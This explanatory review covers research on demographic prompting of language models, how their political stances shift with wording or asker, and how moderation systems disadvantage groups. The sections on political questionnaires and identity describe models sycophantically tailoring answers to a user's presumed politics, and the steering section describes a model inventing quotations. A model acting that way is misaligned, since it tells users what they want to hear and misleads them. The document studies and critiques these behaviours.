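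Occhipinti and colleagues tested demographic prompting on the 23 open models whose default profiles they had measured. They added a line to the prompt, such as "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are White", then asked how offensive, polite or intimate a text was. They compared the model's answers with the named group's ratings, using the similarity score based on earth mover's distance, and subtracted the same model's score without the added line. A positive difference means the added line moved the model's answers closer to the group's ratings.

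For the 12 instruction-tuned models, the average effect was close to zero, but it varied by group. The descriptions moved the models slightly closer to White annotators and men, and further from Black and Asian annotators and from women. Similarity fell most on offensiveness ratings. Telling a tuned model to answer as a Black person lowered its similarity to Black annotators by 0.074, which is equivalent to moving about 30% of its ratings one point further away on the five-point scale. The drop was 0.035 each for Asian annotators and women, and 0.087 for Black women.

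The next table shows how much each group's offensiveness ratings actually differed from the average of all annotators, and how much naming the group changed the models' ratings. The figures are on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.25 is one point on the original scale.

| Group named | Real difference | Shift in base models | Shift in tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.005 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.070 | −0.026 |
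| Asian | −0.003 | −0.031 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | −0.026 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.044 | −0.004 |

Black annotators found the comments more offensive than average, but the tuned models, when told to answer as a Black person, raised their ratings by about 50% more than the real difference. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the models also raised their ratings when told to answer as a woman. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the prompt triggers a stereotype of the group as easily offended.

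Exaggeration alone can't explain the loss for Black annotators. If the tuned models had started at the average of all annotators, their ratings would have been 0.052 too low for Black annotators, and a shift of 0.080 would have reduced the error to 0.028 too high. The loss of 0.074 is nearly as large as the shift, which suggests that these models already rated the comments at least as offensive as Black annotators did, so the upward shift took their ratings further away.

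A gain in similarity can be equally misleading. Asian annotators rated emails as less polite than average, but naming this group in the prompt made the tuned models rate them as more polite. This did not make the models less similar to Asian annotators, because their ratings without a description were already far too low, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.58 for people. Almost any description that raised the models' ratings would have increased the similarity, whichever group it named.

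By contrast, demographic prompting improved 10 of the 11 base models, and on average it helped with every group. Much of the gain on offensiveness probably came from correcting a general error here too, since the base models overrated offensiveness and most descriptions lowered their ratings. But they also got one difference between groups nearly right. The real gap between Black and White annotators was 0.070, and the gap between the base models' shifts for the two groups was 0.075, compared with 0.106 for the tuned models. On politeness, however, both base and tuned models reversed the gap between Black and White annotators.

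Occhipinti and colleagues repeated the experiment with a prompt written as an interview in which the annotator states their own race or gender. The tuned models then did worse with a description than without one for all 16 groups, while the base models' results hardly changed. The losses are therefore not due to the wording of one prompt. Larger models matched annotators better overall but gained no more from demographic prompting than smaller ones did.

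### Reconciling the two results

Amin and colleagues recommend using models to estimate what groups think, while Occhipinti and colleagues warn that demographic prompting can move a model's judgments further from those of the group named in the prompt. Both can be right, partly because their comparisons differ. Amin and colleagues compare a model's estimate with estimates or labels from a few people, whereas Occhipinti and colleagues compare the same model with and without a demographic description. For example, a model could estimate women's views more accurately than four women's labels do, whether or not it is told that it is a woman, and still be less accurate when it is told.

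Amin and colleagues compared models with people only on the judgements of women, men and non-binary people, but the largest losses in Occhipinti and colleagues' study were for Black annotators. The toxicity experiment does not show that a model would estimate Black people's judgements better than a few Black annotators could.

The wording of the task probably matters too. According to *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), a model may describe a group's opinions more accurately than it can simulate people from that group. The study also found that the probabilities a model gives to each answer can be a worse guide to a group's opinions than assuming every answer is equally common. Occhipinti and colleagues relied on such probabilities. When they repeated their analysis using only each model's most likely answer, 14 of the 16 groups still gained or lost as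 before. However, the researchers did not check whether the models would write those same answers. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) reports that, for a large fraction of questions, the distribution a model states has a different most likely answer from the distribution it answers with.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) connects this to training. On questions about the economy, tuned models were better at estimating a group's answers when asked for them directly, while base models were better at answering as members of the group would. Base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, and tuned models roughly doubled them. This fits the contrast between tuned models' good estimates of toxicity and their exaggerated imitations of Black annotators, but the evidence is indirect because it concerns survey opinions. A better test would ask the same models both to estimate a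 group's ratings and to rate as its members would, using the same comments.

A model may also contain information about groups that has little effect on its answers. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) studied Mistral 7B, an older small model, using American survey data on 169 groups, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. For each pair of groups, Robbani measured the distance between their real answers and the distance between the model's internal representations of them. In some parts of the model, the two distances had a correlation of about 0.6 for certain kinds of group, such as those defined by age and party. The correlation was much weaker for groups defined by race and religion.

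Yet replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed the model's predicted answers by less than 2% of their average error. On one question, the survey answers of people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 percentage points, but the model's answers for them differed by only 1.7. Robbani then trained a small program to predict each group's answers from a single internal component of the model. Its predictions were 21% to 31% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers. Ignoring the group and averaging other groups' real answers to the same question was more accurate still. As in the toxicity experiment, information about how people in general respond improved predictions more than the model's information about how groups differ.

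### Adding more attributes

A researcher who finds "a woman" too vague a description might add her age, race, education and politics. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tested every combination of the attributes recorded in five datasets. They asked five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters how a person with those attributes would rate a text. They then measured agreement with the human ratings using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

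Agreement usually peaked when the prompt included one to three attributes, and it was never highest with the full set. On toxicity, Mistral 7B's kappa rose from 0.276 with no description of the annotator to 0.323 when the prompt included the annotator's political affiliation and whether they were LGBTQ. Some combination of attributes improved agreement for four of the five models on this task. On politeness, four of the five did best with no description, and adding the annotator's race cut Llama's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252. Race was the only attribute that helped on offensiveness, and it helped only some models.

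Some of the peak may come from how the researchers chose which results to report. They report the best score for each number of attributes. The toxicity dataset has eight attributes, which gives 56 possible sets of three but only one set of eight, and the best of 56 noisy scores will usually beat a single score. The plain prompt, which has no description, also has just one score, so comparisons with it have the same problem. The losses on politeness are stronger evidence, because even the best of many combinations did not beat the plain prompt.

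It is also hard to predict which attributes will help. Kamruzzaman and colleagues found no reliable link between an attribute's estimated influence on the human ratings and how much it improved a model's agreement. One reason may be that an attribute can matter in opposite ways for different people. In the offensiveness data, for example, men and women tended to differ in which words went with higher ratings, and a short description doesn't specify those words.

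### Outsiders' imitations and flattened groups

Ratings reveal little about how a model portrays a group, so *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) uses written answers. The study put the same questions to 3,200 people in the United States and to four models from 2023, including GPT-4. It covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. For each identity, it compared the models' answers with those of people who had that identity and with those of outsiders imitating them.

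The researchers expected models to resemble the outsiders because web text rarely states who wrote it, and a passage that mentions "a blind person" may well have been written by someone who isn't blind. The results supported this for some identities. When models answered as White people about what it is like to have that identity in America, their answers were closer to outsiders' imitations than to White people's own answers in 23 of 24 comparisons. The same pattern held in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 gave its view on immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

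The labelling tasks did not show this misportrayal. Wang and colleagues asked people and models to explain whether three messages were toxic, and found that stating an identity barely changed the answers. These tasks may leave less room for stereotypes than an open question does. But with only three messages, the experiment could easily have missed the small rating shifts that Occhipinti and colleagues measured over thousands of texts.

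The models also flattened groups, meaning their answers varied less than those of the people they were imitating. All four models did this on nearly every measure. When GPT-4 answered a question 100 times, its answers typically covered only three of the five positions on the researchers' scale. When the models answered as non-binary people, they often described the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored. Non-binary participants gave more varied accounts, and one of them used both "he" and "they".

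Wang and colleagues tried to restore variety to the models' answers by raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. GPT-4's answers became incoherent before they were as varied in meaning as people's. Using a name such as "Darnell Pierre" instead of a label such as "a Black man" often brought answers for Black men and women closer to what members of those groups had written, but did not remove the difference.

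The researchers attribute flattening to training that rewards the most likely text. This explanation is incomplete, because the standard training method penalises a model least when its probabilities match the real frequencies, as with soft labels. Later tuning, which all four models had undergone, is a more likely cause. Occhipinti and colleagues' base models averaged 0.92 and their tuned models 0.27 on a scale where 1 means that a model spreads its probability evenly over the five ratings. Amin and colleagues found that tuning made Gemma 3 12B's estimates about 33 times less variable but increased their average bias from about 1 percentage point to 10.

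Flattening can occur even when demographic prompting improves a model's similarity score. The women who rated the Reddit comment about laws on women's bodies were split between the two ends of the scale. When Occhipinti and colleagues told Llama 70B to answer as a woman, its similarity score with the women's ratings rose from 0.64 to 0.67, but it gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84% and "very offensive" almost none. A forum's moderators would not learn from this answer that one of the four women found the comment very offensive. Asking the model what percentage of women would find the comment offensive at least allows the answer to reflect that disagreement.

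## Whether a model's stance holds when the asker or the wording changes

Suppose a model rates "Calm down, love, it's only a game" 2 out of 5 for offensiveness, but 4 when told that the asker is the woman who received the comment. The 2 would then be weak evidence that the model holds a stance, because a stance has to persist across wordings, contexts and askers.

A model can reasonably change its answer in response to a good argument, as people do. But translating a question about a border dispute into Greek, or mentioning that the asker is a Republican, gives no new reason to prefer one side. Most of the evidence on how stable models' answers are comes from political questions, where researchers can compare them with the answers of many voters.

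### Political questionnaires

The best-known political test is the Political Compass Test, a list of 62 statements such as "The freer the market, the freer the people." Respondents say how strongly they agree or disagree, and their answers place them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) reports that audits since 2023 have consistently placed most models in the left-libertarian quarter.

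Röttger and colleagues (2024) cast doubt on such scores. They found that models' positions on forced-choice questions changed when the models could answer freely, according to Vasilyev's summary in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026).

The test also pushes anyone who tends to agree with statements towards a right-wing score. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, counted 36 statements where agreeing is right-wing and 20 where it is left-wing. A program that agreed with everything would score (36 − 20)/62 ≈ 0.26 on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Models, like people, tend to agree with statements, so their left-wing scores are harder to dismiss as an artefact of the test.

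### An experiment on who is asking

In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel gave this test to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They added questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Of these, 25 came from a quiz that sorts people into political types and 1,540 came from national surveys. For the survey questions, they used earth mover's distance to determine whether a model's answer was closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers.

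All six models leaned left on all three instruments. On the survey questions, their answers were closer to those of Democrats 57% to 63% of the time, and the share was higher on questions that divided the parties more.

The researchers then repeated 587 questions, including the 500 survey questions on which the parties differed most. They added a sentence about the asker before each question but left the question and its answer options unchanged. One version began, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The two stages produced 30,990 responses.

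| Who is asking | Share of the 500 survey questions on which models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nobody specified | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of each model's default |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

When the asker was conservative, every model's answers were closer to Republicans' on most of these questions. Five of the six models also moved to the right of centre on the Political Compass Test, and GPT-4o moved about halfway there. On average, the models' answers moved 0.081 closer to Republicans' with a conservative asker and 0.010 closer to Democrats' with a progressive one, so the shift toward Republicans was about eight times as large.

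Törnberg and Schimmel suspected that the models assumed an unspecified asker was on the left. They returned to the 30 most partisan questions and had each model state which answer the asker wanted to hear before giving its own. When no asker was specified, the models chose the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time, compared with 87% for the progressive asker and 19% for the conservative one. In a separate test, 94% of the models' descriptions of the unspecified asker mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst, and most cited the multiple-choice format as the clue.

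The paper concludes that political audits partly measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. On this account, when an auditor asks a bare survey question, the model tailors its answer to please an academic.

### Testing the accommodation account

The experiment shows convincingly that a model's default score poorly predicts what a conservative user will see. The claim that the default lean comes from guessing who is asking has less support.

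The models' lean changed little when Törnberg and Schimmel also tried three askers with no stated politics. On the 30 most partisan questions, the models' average distance from Democrats' answers was 0.26 by default, 0.29 for "an ordinary American", 0.29 for a retiree filling in a postal survey and 0.25 for a student doing homework. It was 0.72 for the conservative Republican. If the lean were mostly an attempt to please a left-leaning academic, it should have shrunk far more for the retiree.

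The models' statements about what the asker wants are also ambiguous. The models rated the unspecified asker's politics at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly the middle, yet they chose the Democrats' answer as the one this asker wanted. They may have attributed to the asker the answer they would give anyway, in which case the guess would result from their lean rather than explain it.

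The ratio of eight should also be read with caution, because models that side with Democrats on about 73.5% of questions can move at most 26.5 points further toward them but 73.5 points away. As a share of the available room, the models moved about equally far toward each asker. Using the midpoint of each range in the table, they moved 15.5 of 26.5 points (58%) toward the progressive asker and 45 of 73.5 points (61%) toward the conservative one. The ratio also became meaningless when the researchers averaged four runs of each question, because the average shift toward Democrats fell to zero. The large shift for the conservative asker hardly changed.

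Törnberg and Schimmel accept that limited room plays a part. They argue that the models still adapt to the asker, because those furthest left by default shifted furthest right for the conservative (r = 0.80), whereas a model with firm left-wing views should have shifted less. With six models, however, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about zero to 0.98. The researchers also measure each shift from the model's default, so models that started further left would show larger shifts even if every model gave the conservative the same answers.

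On the 30 most partisan questions, the correlation between a model's default distance from Democrats and its shift is −0.83. This matches the paper's result, since a smaller distance means a stronger left lean. Replacing the shift with the model's final distance from Democrats removes the shared term and weakens the correlation to −0.55, which could easily be chance with six models.

People also adjust their answers to the interviewer. Törnberg and Schimmel cite a 1988 study by Anderson, Silver and Abramson on how an interviewer's race affected Black Americans' answers about race. Survey researchers treat such effects as measurement error and don't conclude that respondents have no attitudes. The models' shifts are large enough to reverse most of their answers on partisan questions, but the experiment didn't include people, so it can't show how much more models adjust than people do.

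### Who the asker is and what the asker thinks

A model could read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer as a conservative Republican, in which case it would be following an instruction rather than pleasing the asker. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, largely avoided this ambiguity by telling models that they were writing an analysis for a user, then describing that user's background.

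In one study, researchers wrote 450 short news items about policy, each with evidence for both sides, and asked 13 models for an opinion on each. Some prompts described the user as one of nine American political types, such as "Committed Conservatives". Others included a paragraph arguing for one side, with no indication of who wrote it. Three AI judges scored the answers from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

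All 13 models shifted toward the politics that the user's description suggested, even when the user expressed no opinion. This is better evidence of accommodation than the ambiguous sentence. However, telling a model that its analysis is for a particular user may prompt it to tailor the answer. The table gives the gap between each model's shift for right-leaning users or opinions and its shift for left-leaning ones.

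| Model | Gap from the user's identity | Gap from the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi moved strongly toward the user's presumed politics but away from opinions the user stated. Across the 13 models, the identity and opinion gaps had a correlation of −0.76, so a model that seems stable when users state opinions may be among the least stable when users describe themselves. Identity could override opinion, as when a "Committed Conservative" argued for the left-wing side and Kimi's answer moved 6.9 points to the right. The size of that shift is uncertain because the judges agreed less on prompts that combined identity and opinion.

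A shift based on identity may also be harder to notice. The judges found that 18% of ordinary answers ignored trade-offs and treated one side as the only defensible one. The share rose to 38% when the user stated an opinion, but only to 30% when the prompt gave the user's identity.

*Framing the Narrative* (2026) likewise found that a user's stated ideology affected every model's answers more than any other biographical detail did. It also found that questions phrased in favour of a policy moved the models' stance by 0.74 points on average, while questions phrased against it moved the stance by 0.23 points in the other direction.

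### How far instructions can move a model

Bućan and colleagues wrote twelve paragraph-long descriptions of political outlooks, in sentences such as "You believe ...", and gave seven commercial models a 70-item questionnaire with each description and without any. Across 63,700 responses, the descriptions explained about 88% of the variation on the economic axis and 93% on the social one, while differences between models explained less than 3%.

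These percentages depend heavily on what the researchers chose to vary. Two models might score 40 and 44 by default on a scale from 0 to 100. If one persona moves them to 10 and 14, and another to 90 and 94, the personas account for over 99% of the variation. If the researchers only reword the questions, and each score moves up or down by a point, the difference between the models accounts for about 86% of it. This explains why Sakhawat and colleagues, who kept the persona fixed and varied the wording, attributed more than 90% of the variation to the model.

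The models could still have refused, but they did so only 1.19% of the time when the prompt explicitly allowed refusal. Their compliance suggests that a company can control a chatbot's politics by writing such a description into its system prompt. It is less informative about whether the model has a stance, just as an actor's lines reveal little about the actor's own politics.

The study also helps explain why models seem easier to push to the right. The strongest right-wing economic persona moved the seven models 52 points on average, and the strongest left-wing one moved them 38. But the left-wing persona brought them closer to the left-wing extreme than the right-wing persona did to the right-wing extreme, because six of the seven started on the left.

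A model's default political position doesn't fully explain how it responds to a persona. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, tested seven open models with 200,000 invented personas. Adding a right-authoritarian label to a persona moved every model in the intended direction. Adding a left-libertarian label moved three of the four smallest models to the right on economics, and a lack of room to move further left would not cause that shift. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that a centrist persona left models' answers close to their defaults, so assigning a persona isn't enough by itself to move a model.

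Models also differ in the range of views they will express. *POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025) had models write essays on the Political Compass statements, first with no persona and then with eight extreme ones. Each model's positions covered between under 1% of the compass (Claude 2.1) and 67% (Gemini 2.0 Flash). Gemini's default position was still clearly left-libertarian, so a model can express a wide range of views and still have a strong default lean. A narrow range is hard to interpret because the model may be either unwilling to argue for a view or unable to do it well.

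### Positions that hold and positions that move

Stability also depends on the issue. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, most of them in Asia, the Middle East and Eastern Europe. They recorded each model's majority answer to three versions of a direct question. They then asked again with an argument for the other side, with arguments for both sides, with the question reversed, or in a local language.

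The answer stayed the same under all of these changes in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue (55%). Grok-3-mini changed its stance on five issues and Mistral 7B on 19. No model changed its view that Palestinians are oppressed or that the blockade of Qatar by four Arab states was unjustified.

GPT-5 said that demands for democracy were the main cause of the Arab Spring, then said they weren't after reading a one-sentence counterargument. Historians disagree about this too, so an argument might reasonably change the answer, but one sentence is a weak reason to reverse a view. Changes that depend on the language of the question are more clearly troubling. GPT-4o mini sided with Greece over the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and with Türkiye when asked in Turkish. A likely reason is that Greek and Turkish training texts tend to support their own side. On issues between countries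 with different languages, answers reversed across languages in 36.7% of cases.

A few of the recorded changes in stance may not be real. The researchers treated "Are the Israelis entitled to their land?" as the reverse of the same question about Palestinians, but someone can consistently answer yes to both.

DeepSeek's answers show that a firm stance can have a source other than broad agreement in the training text. It took the Chinese government's side on all five questions about China and held that position under every change on four of them, while most other models took the opposite side. Alali and colleagues suggest that where a model is developed may influence its politics. Their test can't show whether DeepSeek's answers came from its training text or from deliberate tuning.

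To study stability over time, Vasilyev had five chatbot configurations from Anthropic, Google and Mistral score 40 actions by US presidents twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026. Scores ran from −5 to 5 and rated each action's effect on Americans over 50 years. When two different configurations scored the same action on the same day, their scores had opposite signs in only 4.3% of comparisons. All five ranked the administrations in the same order, with averages of 2.65 for Obama, 2.04 for Biden, −0.67 for Trump's first term and −2.95 for his second.

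This is strong evidence of a repeatable judgement, but Vasilyev used one wording and never varied the asker. The scores might have been quite different if the prompt had mentioned a conservative Republican. Consistency also doesn't show that the judgements are correct, since models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

The study also found that changes in a chatbot's service make it harder to attribute a stance to the chatbot. After Mistral moved the account to a new version of its service partway through the month, the chatbot's average confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5 and its scores became milder, although the prompt was the same. Claude Opus 5 gave noticeably more neutral answers on five days in September, then returned to normal, with no explanation in the interface. A user who asked on one of those days could have mistaken a temporary change in the service for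 the model's settled view.

### Political information inside a model

Researchers can also look for political information in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) fed 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress into Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and recorded its activations. Tam then trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations, to predict whether a Republican or a Democrat wrote each tweet. Given one tweet from each party, the probe would rank them correctly about 94% of the time.

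This shows that the model represents partisan differences, as expected of a program that learned to predict text by both parties. A political reporter needs the same knowledge and may support neither party. To test whether this knowledge affects what the model writes, Tam changed the activations along the direction the probe had found, then had the model complete sentences on 150 topics.

A push to the left made the model describe Medicare for All, a proposal for universal public health insurance, as "more equitable and effective". A push to the right made it call the proposal "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attribute a quotation to a real Republican congressman. Tam could find no source for that quotation or for many others the model gave. Neither push changed the model's advice about which car to buy very much.

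The results were less consistent than these examples suggest. Both pushes produced arguments against repealing Obamacare. On adding judges to the Supreme Court, the leftward push produced a warning about a "grave threat" to democracy, while the rightward push produced an argument that the idea was legal. Removing the partisan direction made some answers neutral but left others leaning one way.

Tam concludes that the model infers a user's politics and adapts to them. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the probe was trained on politicians' tweets and the sentences contained no information about a user. A better test would be to describe a conservative user to the model, check whether its activations move in the Republican direction, and then see whether cancelling that movement also cancels the change in its answer.

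*The Neutral Mask* (2026) applies the same direction to the model's base version and reports that later training left the partisan structure intact. If so, a neutral tone may be fairly superficial, and a prompt may still bring out the partisan information.

A model can also represent information but make little use of it. In Robbani's study of Mistral 7B, changing the whole identity in the prompt barely changed the answers. Robbani also replaced the model's activations for one group with those for another, one layer at a time. For the kind of group that the model represented most accurately, no replacement had an effect that remained statistically significant after correction. The clearest effect was for a kind of group that the model represented poorly.

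### What developers count as neutral

Two developers published tests of political bias in late 2025, each based on a different standard. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) starts from the principle that ChatGPT should have no political bias "in any direction" and should be objective by default. Its test pairs each prompt, from neutral to emotionally charged, with a reference answer that follows OpenAI's own rules for model behaviour. An automated grader looks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, escalating it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason.

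According to the summary in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, OpenAI's models stayed nearly objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on charged ones. GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier models. Edwards (2025) argued in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* that the details of OpenAI's test don't match the company's talk of objectivity. Several of the faults it checks for concern how a chatbot treats its user, so a model could avoid them and still favour one party's answers on a survey. The test is still relevant to accommodation because it penalises a model for amplifying an angry user's opinion. Fu and colleagues adapted parts of it to find one-sided answers in their own experiment.

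Anthropic tests its models for political bias with pairs of prompts that make opposite requests on the same topic. It has reported political bias assessments for each of its models since February 2025. In the example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, one prompt asks for an argument that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare and the other for an argument that it weakens healthcare. The grader checks whether the two answers are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refuses. The standard, quoted in Fortune (2025), is to treat competing views "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis".

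This standard is symmetry, which doesn't require deciding which side is right. That is sensible for disputes about values, but when the evidence strongly favours one side, two equally persuasive essays may mislead readers. Anthropic concedes that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

Even measuring symmetry requires judgement. Anthropic used Claude as its main grader and checked 250 prompts with GPT-5. The two graders differed most over Llama 4, according to the *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one was polite and neutral but hadn't done what the prompt asked.

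A third standard is whether users notice a slant. Harrison (2025) describes research by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in popular models. Prompting many of the models to be more neutral made more users trust them. A chatbot could appear neutral by this standard if it told each user something agreeable.

The table compares how two imaginary models would probably do on each kind of test. One gives everybody the same mildly left-wing answers, and the other agrees with whoever is asking. Both can write good essays for either side on request.

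| Test | Same left-wing answers for everyone | Agrees with whoever asks |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire with no asker specified | Leans left | Depends on the asker it infers |
| OpenAI | Loses marks if it presents the answers as its own opinions | Loses marks for escalating users' views |
| Anthropic | Passes | Passes |
| Users' perceptions | Many users notice a slant | Few users notice a slant |

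Anthropic's test would give both imaginary models the same result, even though only the first has a political stance. The test can miss this difference in real models too. Anthropic presented Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one of the most even-handed models in its comparison, but in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment it was one of the six models that sided with Democrats by default and with Republicans when a conservative asked.

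## Who gains and who loses

Suppose a forum replaces its annotators with a language model, and the model leaves up "Calm down, love, it's only a game". This benefits the man who wrote the comment and leaves the woman who received it without help. The forum now applies the judgement of people who hear the phrase as harmless. A researcher who uses the model's labels to measure rudeness gets a lower figure than the woman's own labels would give. The firm that sells the model earns the same fee whichever label the model produces.

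Annotators lose paid work but no longer have to read abuse. Chehbouni and colleagues accept that automation can spare moderators traumatic material, but they say these jobs are many workers' main source of income and would rather see better working conditions. Researchers save money by using models, but Chehbouni and colleagues think it is unclear who will eventually bear the wider burdens.

Someone whose ratings the model matches closely may also write in a dialect that it flags, or belong to a group that other people's posts attack. So a model can match a group's ratings and still serve its members badly.

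### One threshold and two groups

An invented example shows how this can happen. A model scores a forum's 1,000 comments from 1 to 5 for offensiveness. As before, the first group finds pet names harmless but objects to jokes about its accent, while the second group objects to pet names but finds the accent jokes harmless. The model typically gives pet names 2.4 and accent jokes 3.8, so its scores are closer to the first group's. The last two columns show how many comments the forum removes at a threshold of 3 or 2.

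| Kind of comment | Number | First group's view | Second group's view | Removed above 3 | Removed above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary remarks | 600 | Harmless | Harmless | 12 | 90 |
| Slurs and threats | 100 | Abusive | Abusive | 90 | 98 |
| Pet names for strangers | 200 | Harmless | Abusive | 20 | 150 |
| Accent jokes | 100 | Abusive | Harmless | 80 | 95 |

The next table counts the mistakes by each group's own standard.

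| Threshold and group | Wrongful removals | Missed abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3, first group | 32 of 800 (4%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Above 3, second group | 92 of 700 (13%) | 190 of 300 (63%) |
| Above 2, first group | 240 of 800 (30%) | 7 of 200 (4%) |
| Above 2, second group | 185 of 700 (26%) | 52 of 300 (17%) |

With the threshold at 3, the second group fares much worse. If its members complain and the forum lowers the threshold to 2, the forum catches most of the pet names but also removes many comments that the first group considers friendly. The first group then counts slightly more mistakes than the second (247 versus 237), even though the model's scores haven't changed and it still resembles the first group.

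No threshold would satisfy the second group, because the model scores accent jokes above pet names. Any threshold that removes most of the pet names would remove nearly all the accent jokes too. To fix this, the forum would have to change the scores themselves by using different training labels, different instructions or a different model.

### Dialect and reclaimed words

The best-known harm of this kind concerns African American English. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that features of the dialect correlated with higher toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Classifiers trained on those datasets learned the pattern and were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in the dialect or came from someone who identified as African American. Part of the bias came from how annotators read the tweets, since they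 were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them it was in the dialect.

*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) cites a false-positive rate of up to 46% from that work, which means a classifier flagged almost half of the dialect posts that annotators had labelled harmless. The real rate of wrongful flags may have been higher, because this figure leaves out harmless posts that the annotators had labelled abusive.

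Filters can remove much of a dialect's text before anyone labels it. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined the web-text collection C4, whose filter drops pages containing any word on a blocklist. The filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of the documents.

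More recent filters still favour White speakers' English. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality, and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American texts. Three native speakers of the dialect also checked C4 texts picked out by the classifier that both studies used to identify it. They found features of the dialect in fewer than half of these texts, many of which were lists of search terms and rappers' names. So some of the documents behind the 42% figure probably weren't in the dialect, and its true share of the training text may be even smaller than 0.07%.

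The bias can also enter when developers train a model on preferences. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) gave reward models matched texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. The models agreed with human preferences 4% less often on the African American Language texts and frequently gave them lower scores.

Reclaimed slurs are a harder test, because the same word can express friendship or contempt. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, and four moderation systems on 300 social media posts that contained one of three slurs. At least five members of the community concerned had judged whether each post used the word in a reclaimed sense.

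Cohen's kappa between the systems and the annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. On the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, nearly every system agreed with the annotators less often than chance would predict. About 59% of all the posts used the word in a reclaimed sense, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been more accurate than almost every system.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The researchers asked annotators to assume that each post's author belonged to the community, while the basic prompt gave models only a definition of the task. WildGuard, which flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, was built to judge requests to chatbots, not posts. But a forum's moderation system usually doesn't know who wrote a post either, so people who use these words among friends would still have their posts removed.

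Chance and Chang also gave ShieldGemma, one of the moderation systems, an instruction that reclaimed language doesn't break the rules. Its score for finding reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64 out of 1. However, the average probability of a violation it assigned to hateful uses also fell, by 0.06, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed ones. As in the forum example, writers gained some protection from wrongful removal, while the people the slurs target lost some protection from abuse.

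### Protection that depends on the service and the language

Commercial moderation services both miss hateful texts and flag harmless ones, and a poorly set threshold explains only some of these mistakes. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five services with over five million queries in 2024. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset, Perspective API missed 75% of the hateful texts. It scored a random hateful text above a random harmless one 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more. Google's text moderation service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. Its scores separated the hateful texts from the harmless ones no better than chance, so changing the threshold would not have helped.

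A group's protection can also depend on which moderation system a platform uses. Fasching and Lelkes, in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems and found that they often treated the same content differently. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, the systems were more consistent about groups defined by sexual orientation, race and gender than about those defined by education, class or interests. Laws and public debate tend to concern the first set of groups, which may be why developers have tested for them more carefully.

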